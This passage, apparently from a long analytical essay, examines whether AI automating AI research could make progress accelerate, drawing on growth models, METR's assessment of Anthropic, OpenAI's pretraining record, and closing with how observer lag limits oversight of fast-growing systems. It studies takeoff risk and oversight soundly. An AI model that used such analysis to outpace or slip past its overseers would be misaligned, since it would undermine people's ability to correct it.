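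The definition also makes jumps harder to detect in a fast-moving field. A fourfold improvement is 70 years of progress for a technology that improves by 2% a year, but only two years for one that doubles annually. Chess programs and image recognition were both improving quickly, so only an enormous improvement would have counted as a ten-year jump. Their smooth records are therefore weaker evidence for gradualism than they first appear.

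### Smooth per cycle, sudden per year

Much of the disagreement depends on whether "gradual" refers to progress per cycle or per year. If each research cycle improves a system by 2%, the system improves in a year by a factor of about 2.7 with 50 cycles (1.02⁵⁰) and about 20,000 with 500 cycles (1.02⁵⁰⁰).

| Time between observations | Growth with 50 cycles a year | Growth with 500 cycles a year |
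|---|---|---|
| One cycle | 2% | 2% |
| One week | 2% | 21% |
| One month | 9% | 2.3-fold |
| One year | 2.7-fold | 20,000-fold |

A developer who tests every version sees the same smooth curve in both cases. Someone who looks once a year sees a system 20,000 times better than the last one they saw. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky similarly compares an investment that returns 100-fold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. Reinvested every hour, the second grows about 6,300-fold in a year. For this reason, he expects a self-improving AI to prefer rewriting its code to waiting for new chips.

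Under AI Impacts' definition, the year's 20,000-fold gain would not count as a jump of even ten years. At the old pace of 50 cycles a year, 500 cycles would have taken ten years. They took one, so the system is only nine years ahead of its trend. It would be fair for Christiano to call this continuous progress and for someone who checks only once a year to call it an explosion.

Human evolution also looks gradual from one generation to the next but fast relative to the history of life. If some ability grew a thousandfold over the 250,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees, it grew by an average of less than 0.003% per generation, too little for parents to notice in their young. Yet all those generations span only a tiny part of the history of life.

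The example assumes that each cycle keeps adding 2%, but the gain per cycle often falls. On an experience curve with a learning rate of 20%, ten times as many attempts reduce costs by only about half. Extra cycles then add far less, and even someone who checks once a year might see no dramatic change. The example also assumes that performance is what matters, but a system may have to pass a threshold before it can do something important, as aeroplanes did before they could cross the Atlantic. The 2% step that crosses the threshold can have a large effect, and testing every version reveals that effect in advance only if the developer knows which threshold to watch.

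The number of cycles per year may itself rise gradually. In the 2021 debate, Christiano imagined AI that makes the whole field move twice as fast, then doubles the pace again after six months and again after another three. If a faster pace means more cycles of the same size, a field that starts at 50 cycles a year would go to 100, then 200, then 400. Six months at 100 cycles a year and three months at 200 both contain 50 cycles, so each doubling takes the same amount of work but half as long as the one before.

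## Can a fast research loop speed itself up?

A fast research loop does not necessarily get faster. Karpathy's agent runs about 12 experiments an hour, but the small language model it improves does none of the research, so the hundredth experiment takes as long as the first. If the improved model took over the agent's job, later experiments could be quicker or achieve more.

AI that does AI research can raise the gain per cycle or shorten the cycle, two effects that the philosopher Toby Ord separates in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example of a shrinking cycle in 1985. Suppose AI researchers need two years to make computers twice as fast. Running on the faster computers, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, and so on. These times add up to four years, by which point the computers would be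 infinitely fast. Factories can't produce a new generation of chips in a few minutes, so the doubling times must stop halving before then.

### Returns to research effort

Suppose AI does all the research at a company with a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, which speeds up progress. But the researchers have already found the easier improvements, so the next one takes more work.

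Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, express this balance as

growth rate of software = c × A^(λ − β)

Here A is the quality of the software and c is a constant. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the growing difficulty of new ideas divides it by 2^β each time software doubles. The returns to research effort are the ratio of the two exponents:

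r = λ / β

If r is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the harder ideas, and each doubling of software takes less time than the one before. If r is 1, the pace stays the same, and if r is below 1, progress slows. In the table below, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
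| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r that the researchers Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill derived from historical data. The estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. Averaging across the subfields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software then raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings, when software is roughly 360 times better. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

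This projection of a tenfold pace within about a year and a half counts from the point when AI has taken over all AI research. It also assumes that r stays at its estimated level and that no other bottleneck appears. Physical limits must eventually bring r below 1, but nobody knows how far software can improve before then.

The estimates are imprecise. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third interval rules out a slowdown. Compute also grew rapidly during the years the data cover, and some of the apparent software progress may have depended on that growth, which would make the true r lower. Most estimates leave out post-training, which could make the true r higher.

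Such adjustments greatly change the estimate of r in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). Davidson and Houlden start from 1.4 for image recognition and double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models. Including post-training raises it to 4. They then reduce it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever larger systems to explore, and to 1.2 because software would be closer to its limits. Their final range is 0.4 to 3.6.

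The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. This is surprisingly high, because people working at the same time tend to duplicate one another's work. In the standard growth model that Ord describes, λ is at most 1. Davidson and Houlden's median for the equivalent quantity is only 0.3, partly because the researchers they model share a fixed amount of compute. With that value and the same r of 1.4, progress would take about six years to become ten times as fast, instead of a year and a half.

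Davidson and Houlden still expect rapid progress, because full automation would bring a large speedup before any feedback. They imagine AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Their median estimate is an immediate eightfold speedup in software progress. They see about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within a single year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. A company could get the initial speedup even if r were below 1, but progress would then slow again.

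Feedback can also begin before AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or staff, each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capability would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure since coding agents appeared at roughly 9%, although they think it has been rising.

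### When one stage stays the same length

The equation for r treats better software as if it helped the researchers immediately. But if an improvement requires a new base model, the company has to train that model first. Suppose a 12-month cycle consists of nine months of research and three months of training. If research becomes ten times faster, the cycle takes

9/10 + 3 = 3.9 months

The company then completes cycles about three times as fast, not ten.

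| Speed of research | Length of cycle | Speed of whole cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 7.5 months | 1.6 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 3.9 months | 3.1 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 3.1 months | 3.9 times faster |
| Instantaneous | 3 months | 4 times faster |

The company could instead keep the nine-month research stage and do ten times as much research before each training run, which would give it a larger gain per cycle. But its AI researchers would spend those nine months working with the old model, with no new full-size run to learn from.

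The speed of a feedback loop matters less if more researchers working at once can make up for fewer rounds of feedback. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Likewise, an AI company with more chips can run more experiments at once, but each experiment still has steps that must wait for earlier ones.

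Trammell argues that acceleration also depends on how quickly researchers get better at dividing up their work and combining the results. If this ability improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual condition on r still holds. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology improves, progress accelerates less. If it improves more slowly than the technology, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. Hardly anyone has tried to measure which case applies to AI.

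Ord considers a research cycle that can't be shortened below a minimum length. If each cycle improves AI by 50%, a 12-month cycle gives 1.5-fold growth a year. Shortening the cycle raises that rate, but if the cycle can't go below three months, annual growth levels off at 1.5⁴, or about fivefold. Ord finds it plausible that AI growth would speed up while cycles shorten, hold steady once they stop shortening, and then slow near the limits of the technology. He warns that even a constant tenfold speedup could be dangerous, because it would bring a decade of progress every year.

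A delay that grows or shrinks with the rest of the cycle has a milder effect than a fixed one. Forethought, a research group that studies the possible effects of advanced AI, discusses the example of training data. Once AI is better than human experts, developers can no longer improve its training data by paying experts for demonstrations, so each advance may take longer. If every step takes 50% longer, doubling times of 12, 8.5 and 6 months become 18, 12.7 and 9, and progress accelerates as before. If every step instead takes an extra three months, the times become 15, 11.5 and 9 months, and they keep falling but can never drop below three months.

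Progress can also stall when AI improves only part of a process. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts". Suppose two necessary parts of training each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Training then needs 55% as much compute as before, a 1.8-fold improvement. Further work on the same part cannot raise the total improvement above twofold.

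### Why five doublings become six

A company could shorten training from three months as it speeds up research. Tom Davidson considered this case in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He started from a rough estimate that, after full automation, software has to double five times before research goes twice as fast. He thought the true number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

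In the 12-month example, five doublings of efficiency shorten the research stage from nine months to 4.5. Training still takes three months, so the cycle lasts 7.5. To halve the whole cycle, the company also has to halve the training time, which it can do with a sixth doubling. Normally, it would use that doubling to train a better model with the same compute, but here it trains an equally good model with half the compute, in half the time. The cycle then takes six months, with 4.5 for research and 1.5 for training.

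With retraining, software must therefore double 20% more times before research goes twice as fast, but progress still accelerates. The effect is larger when feedback is very strong. If one doubling would be enough without retraining, retraining raises the number to two.

Davidson assumes that research stops during training. In practice, researchers can keep working, which should reduce the delay. He also assumes that a company can spread the training work across its chips well enough to finish in half the time. Each parameter update starts from the result of the previous one, so the chips have to complete each update in half the time, which halving the amount of calculation does not guarantee. If the chips can't do this, retraining could slow progress much more.

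When Davidson and Houlden later added the extra doubling to their simulations, the chance of at least three years of progress in one year changed by only one percentage point.

Davidson's spreadsheet model gives a much longer delay. It begins just after a 100-day training run has produced AI that can do all AI research, when software is already improving about ten times as fast as it did in early 2025. If every improvement takes effect immediately, software in the model becomes infinitely good after about five months. If the company continually retrains its AI, this takes about 16 months. Real progress would reach some limit before infinity, but the comparison still shows how much retraining delays the acceleration.

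Davidson attributes the difference between the two results mainly to the length of training runs when the acceleration begins. In the six-doublings calculation, training gets shorter as research gets faster, so runs are already short by the time progress is ten times faster. In the spreadsheet, progress is ten times faster but training still takes 100 days. When Davidson shortened the initial run to 30 days, the delay fell from 11 months to five, and software reached infinity after ten months instead of 16.

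The spreadsheet's figures of five and 16 months assume that the pace of research doubles after three doublings of software, not five. The version with retraining also uses half its compute for training, while the other version uses all of it for research, so some of the delay comes from doing less research.

Davidson thinks the spreadsheet is more realistic if full automation arrives suddenly, and the six-doublings calculation is more realistic if it arrives gradually. To avoid the longer delay, developers would have to start shortening their largest runs before full automation.

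### Can researchers replace experiments?

If a company has a hundred times as many AI researchers but no more chips, each researcher gets a hundredth as much compute for experiments. The extra researchers might compensate by choosing experiments more carefully and designing smaller ones, in which case labour can substitute for compute. But if every important idea needs a large test run, labour and compute are complements, and a shortage of chips limits progress however many researchers there are.

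Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies use σ% more compute per worker. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 data. Compute became much cheaper relative to labour over this period, and the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it. The resulting estimate was 2.58, so labour and compute appeared to be good substitutes.

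The result reversed when Whitfill and Wu assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. If compute becomes ten times cheaper but the largest runs use a hundred times as much, an experiment of that size costs ten times as much as before. On this assumption, companies were spending a growing share of their budgets on experiments even as experiments became more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't easily replace them with labour. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

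The choice between these estimates matters more than the exact value of r. If labour can replace compute, an r above 1 is enough for progress to accelerate. If it can't, progress keeps accelerating only if better software makes further improvements so much easier that progress would have accelerated even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

More efficient training doesn't solve the problem if the company uses it to train more capable models, because the experiments have to match those models. Learning more from small experiments would help. If tests at a thousandth of full size were reliable, the company could run a thousand times as many as it could at full size. But that gain would come only once, so small experiments would have to keep becoming more informative for acceleration to continue.

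Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments a company could run, and the effect of that number is one of the things they were trying to measure. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate "badly wrong". Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

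A fixed stock of chips could also reduce r itself. Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest efficiency gains have come from methods that help more at larger scale, so researchers may find fewer such methods if training runs stop growing. Forethought's article on data suggests that software might then improve only half as fast, which would halve r and bring the entire range of 1.2 to 1.9 below 1. But in a note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill write that they don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

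### Shorter routes and slower loops

Companies can avoid some long training runs by improving a model they already have. The version of Davidson's spreadsheet without retraining applies to changes that take effect almost immediately, such as better prompts, better tools and cheaper ways of running the model. Further post-training takes longer, but much less time than training a new base model.

These methods may not be enough for long. Davidson and Houlden suspect that post-training brings rapidly diminishing returns when the base model stays the same. Ord argues that an agent that repeatedly rewrites the software around it would also soon run out of useful changes. Each round might take seconds, but that software is only a small part of what makes AI good at research. A company can use more efficient training to replace the base model sooner, but it then gives up some of the capability it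 could have gained from the same efficiency.

Better hardware would relieve the shortage of compute, but it takes longer to arrive. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) compares the delays and estimates the odds that progress would accelerate once AI had automated each kind of work.

| Work that AI has automated | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates |
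|---|---|---|
| Software research | About three months, to train a new model | About 50% |
| Software research and chip design | Many months, to produce enough new chips | About 75% |
| Software research, chip design and chip production | Years, to build new factories | About 90% |

Factories can start making a new chip design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that producing as many new chips as already exist would take about a year. They give hardware better odds because its returns have historically been higher. Computing per dollar has doubled about five times for each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research, though research labour alone would achieve less. In chip production, twice as many robots could build roughly twice as many factories and robots. The odds are the researchers' judgements and leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

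The software loop is therefore the fastest of the three but the least likely to keep accelerating by itself. If a shortage of compute for experiments stalled it, new chips could restart it, but the company would have to wait for factories to make them.

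## Has AI research sped up, and is AI the cause?

Theory can show when a research loop would accelerate, but data is needed to tell whether one has. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the speedup. Later that month OpenAI published figures with an even sharper change in pace for pretraining. Both changes have other possible explanations in which AI plays a much smaller part.

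### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR, but let METR use its models for free.

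The public case in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user dprkay replotted the data and put the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15.

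The estimate depends on which models METR includes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no lasting change of pace. A larger model can cause one such jump without speeding up later research. The unreleased models that METR could see fit this explanation badly. By dprkay's reading, a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matches the data quite well. When METR added other developers' models to the analysis, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests. METR's alternative analyses together gave a range of 1.1 to 2.9.

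METR put the speedup at "around twice", but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how well it applies to other work. Anthropic had said in a public document in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Both estimates use Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

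METR is less certain about the cause. It guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the change in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, so any speedup has come from people working with AI.

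Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. It also removed METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI, so readers have to trust METR's judgement much more on the cause than on the change of pace.

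### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speedup

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates the researchers' speedup in three steps. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

The first step separates software from chips. Researchers look for compute multipliers, which are improvements that let a training run achieve what would otherwise take more compute. Cotra assumes that capability depends on effective compute:

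effective compute = compute multipliers × training compute

The growth rates of training compute and the multipliers add up to the total growth rate. Suppose each used to supply half of the total. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the total requires the multipliers to supply 1.5 times the old total instead of 0.5, so they must grow three times as fast. If they had supplied two-thirds of the growth, they would have to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra puts the figure at 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

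The second step separates researchers' labour from the compute they use for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

software progress ∝ labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function. If experiment compute stays on its previous trend, labour has to rise with the square of the speedup, so twice the software progress takes four times the labour.

The third step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows about as fast as before. AI's help therefore has to keep increasing to maintain the new pace. Cotra suggests that after several months, the original four- to ninefold speedup would have to grow to about tenfold.

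Squaring makes the answer very sensitive to the starting estimate. The table below applies the first two steps to several of METR's figures, assuming that software supplied half of the earlier growth and that AI caused the whole speedup.

| Overall pace compared with before | Software progress | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
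| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR's range of plausible speedups, 1.3 to 3, therefore becomes a range of 2.6 to 25 in labour, even before the third step.

Cotra compares a tenfold speedup to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. This is a stricter measure than having ten times as many researchers, because ten people can't do one person's work ten times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt calls it serial labour acceleration. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he describes a fourfold version as staff working four hours in every hour, including in meetings. When he wrote it, he thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was helping that much.

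Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold speedup, close to the calculated figure. But people judge their own productivity poorly. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey about AI research and found that the answers provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and partly because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, instead started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Under standard economic assumptions, he argued, coding agents alone were making individual researchers more than twice as productive. Most of the eightfold rise in code could therefore be work that was hardly worth doing before AI made it easier.

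The Cobb–Douglas assumption is the weakest part of the calculation. It implies that enough extra labour can always make up for a lack of experiments. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on whether this is true. If labour and compute are strong complements, extra labour alone could not have tripled software progress, and the company must also have increased its experiment compute.

### Did Anthropic buy its speedup?

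Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it did. Researchers who can test more ideas need more chips to test them on, so a company whose researchers become three times as productive has good reason to triple its experiment compute. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt that is close to Cotra's:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

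Tripling software progress takes 7.4 times as much labour if experiment compute stays fixed, but only three times as much if compute also triples. In the second case, labour accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45%. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. Dividing that 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to experiment compute.

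METR's confidence about training compute doesn't address this objection, because experiments use a separate share of a company's chips. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR looked for obstacles and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But a company can avoid a bottleneck in experiments by buying more chips, which Tadepalli thinks happened.

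Anthropic had more chips to use. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include the cost of serving customers. For Tadepalli's argument to work, experiment compute must also have grown faster than before. If it had always grown fourfold a year, that growth would already have been part of the old pace and couldn't explain an acceleration.

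Labour also gets more of the credit if each extra chip costs more than the last, because a company will then add fewer of them. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports his calculation that AI would deserve the full 80% only if the cost of an extra unit of compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling.

Even on Tadepalli's account, Anthropic bought the chips because of AI. The dispute is about what AI could do without them. In his formula, tripling researchers' productivity without adding compute makes software progress 1.8 times as fast, instead of three times. Tripling compute without AI's help makes it 1.6 times as fast. This matters for forecasts because a company can give every researcher a better model almost at once, but new chips take time to make.

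### Reasoning models arriving late

A change in training methods could also explain the speedup, even if AI didn't help with research. In 2024 developers began to use much more reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. This produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because of these models. Reasoning models' scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models.

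*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a LessWrong thread that still receives new comments, separates the trend by company. The 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's. The slope of its scores roughly doubled and then stayed about constant. Anthropic's slope did not double until late 2025, and it too has been roughly constant since. If coding agents caused Anthropic's doubling, it is odd that OpenAI had a similar one before agents were good enough to help much. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

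METR's assessment is compatible with part of this account. METR thinks non-AI factors probably influenced the change in late 2025, and it credits AI mainly with sustaining the acceleration rather than starting it. But OpenAI's example shows that a new training method can also sustain a faster pace for a year or more, so the persistence of Anthropic's faster pace doesn't settle whether AI is sustaining it. METR may have had good reasons for rejecting the training-method explanation, but Anthropic redacted them.

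A longer record would help distinguish between these explanations. If the speedup came from a late start with reinforcement learning, the slope should change once, then stay steady or fall. The slope could steepen again if AI keeps getting better at research. One year of scores from a handful of models is too little to tell a straight line from a gentle curve.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

Pretraining loss might seem a better measure, since it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the company's internal record of this loss under another name, log-perplexity. OpenAI tested its base models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

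Cotra and Denain, with Cunningham, fitted to the record two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A drop of 0.117 takes nine months at the later rate and would have taken more than five years at the earlier one.

The early part of the line is nearly flat. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, but almost entirely through post-training. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

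A backlog of unapplied improvements could produce this pattern. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements, then solved the problem and applied them all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. OpenAI had also acquired far more computing power, so it could follow Spud with several larger runs in quick succession. On this account, human researchers worked at an ordinary pace, and progress looked sudden because OpenAI applied their improvements together.

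The numbers are consistent with this. Suppose the nine months at the new rate included two years of delayed progress as well as nine months of normal progress. The fall of 0.117 would then cover 2.75 years, or 0.043 a year. That is about twice the 0.022 a year measured before 2026, but the stall would have lowered the measured rate. If the loss fell by 0.043 in one normal year and not at all in two stalled years, the average would be 0.014 a year, which is not far from 0.022.

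According to gw, Cotra and Denain should have included this explanation and treated it as the default. The next few models should help to test it. If it is right, the loss should soon fall more slowly as the backlog runs out, whereas AI that improves pretraining could keep it falling quickly. OpenAI's record also includes an internal model, left out of METR's fit, with a lower loss than GPT-6.2. The lower loss shows that progress had not stopped, but one more large training run could explain it.

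The measurement may also exaggerate the bend. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small, and Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out. He also mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into pieces. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it could distort the earlier line but is unlikely to have created a break in 2026. In December Anthropic published its own pretraining loss, which has also fallen over time. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) mainly discusses whether companies should use loss to set limits on development.

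Models can improve with little change in pretraining loss, so a sevenfold change in loss does not mean sevenfold faster progress in what they can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. At Anthropic's recent pace of 29 points a year, that 22-point gap would be nine months of progress, if the two scales are comparable.

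The reverse has happened since February. The loss broke sharply from its trend, but two indices of capability, including Epoch AI's, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens (pieces of text). Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers. A company could therefore make its base models much better at prediction without improving long chains of reasoning equally.

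### More experiments at OpenAI

Two OpenAI studies of its researchers' work come closer than company-wide trends to showing what changed inside the research loop. The first, *Research acceleration* (2026), appeared in September and reported that researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000.

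The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August and rose with the use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the compute available to researchers also grew substantially, which makes it hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents. The count also doesn't show whether each experiment finished sooner or taught researchers more. A researcher with ten agents might run ten experiments at once but wait just as long for each result.

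OpenAI's second study, in November, gave more detail on where agents do well. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a trained model. They completed 46% of research tasks lasting several hours without human help. Having agents check runs probably shortens some cycles, because an agent can restart a failed run overnight, while a researcher might not notice the failure until morning.

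People still made most of the decisions. In the September study, high-level planning was a small part of what agents did. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expected overall progress to grow more slowly than its output of code and experiments.

### Why more trials may not bring better ideas

A simple calculation shows how agents that chose their own ideas could run thousands of experiments and still fail to match a training method that people had invented. Suppose the value of ideas from one source follows a bell curve, and a researcher tests some at random and keeps the best. The table gives the expected value of the best idea, in standard deviations above the mean.

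| Ideas tested | Expected value of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

The first ten trials help a lot. Barlark quotes an Anthropic researcher, interviewed by METR, who said people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. But going from 1,000 trials to 10,000 adds less than half as much as going from one to ten. If the human method is five standard deviations better than the average idea, an agent would need about 3.5 million trials to have a good chance of finding something as good.

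Improving the average idea by one standard deviation raises the expected result about as much as running 100 experiments instead of 10. The table also assumes that all the ideas are different, but Prime Intellect's agents mostly proposed similar ones. Testing 100 versions of the same idea may be little better than testing 10.

Noise makes the search look more successful than it is. If random differences between runs are as large as the real differences between ideas, the best of 100 results will appear about 3.5 standard deviations better than average, but only half of that gain will be real. An agent that reports the winning score without repeating the run will overstate its gain twofold, even if it reports honestly. Repeating the most promising runs would correct the error, but each repeat uses compute that could have tested another idea.

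## How quickly must an overseer respond to a fast process?

When research speeds up, its overseers have less time to respond to each change. Oversight is itself a feedback loop, in which someone measures what a system is doing, decides whether to intervene, and acts. Observer lag includes the time taken by all three stages, and the system keeps changing throughout.

### Growth during the delay

Suppose a quantity doubles every D, and observer lag is L. By the time the response takes effect, the quantity has grown by a factor of

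2^(L/D)

| Observer lag | Doubling every week | Doubling every month | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1.10 | 1.02 | 1.002 |
| One week | 2 | 1.17 | 1.01 |
| One month | 20 | 2 | 1.06 |
| Three months | 8,200 | 8 | 1.19 |

Only the ratio of the response lag (L) to the doubling time (D) matters, so a lag of seconds can be too long. If an operator of Fermi's pile had taken five seconds to respond, the radiation would have risen by 3%, but without the delayed neutrons it would have doubled 50 times.

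Shorter research cycles can speed up the response too, if developers use the same cycles to find and test a fix. The danger comes from the part of the response that doesn't speed up with the research. Suppose a capability doubles every ten cycles, a fix takes ten cycles to develop, and approval takes another 30 days however short the cycles are. With one-week cycles, the capability doubles every 70 days and the fix arrives after 100 days, by which time the capability has grown 2.7-fold. With one-day cycles, it doubles every ten days and the fix arrives after 40 days, so it grows 16-fold. If approval took three days instead of 30, the growth with one-day cycles would be only 2.5-fold.

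### How much delay a correction can tolerate

Sometimes an overseer wants to hold a quantity near a target, and pushes back harder the further it drifts. Engineers call this proportional feedback. Let y be the distance from the target, g the rate at which it grows if left alone, k the strength of the correction, and τ the delay between measuring and correcting. Then

dy/dt = g × y(t) − k × y(t − τ)

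Without a delay, any k greater than g brings y back to zero. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, show that with a delay, no value of k works unless
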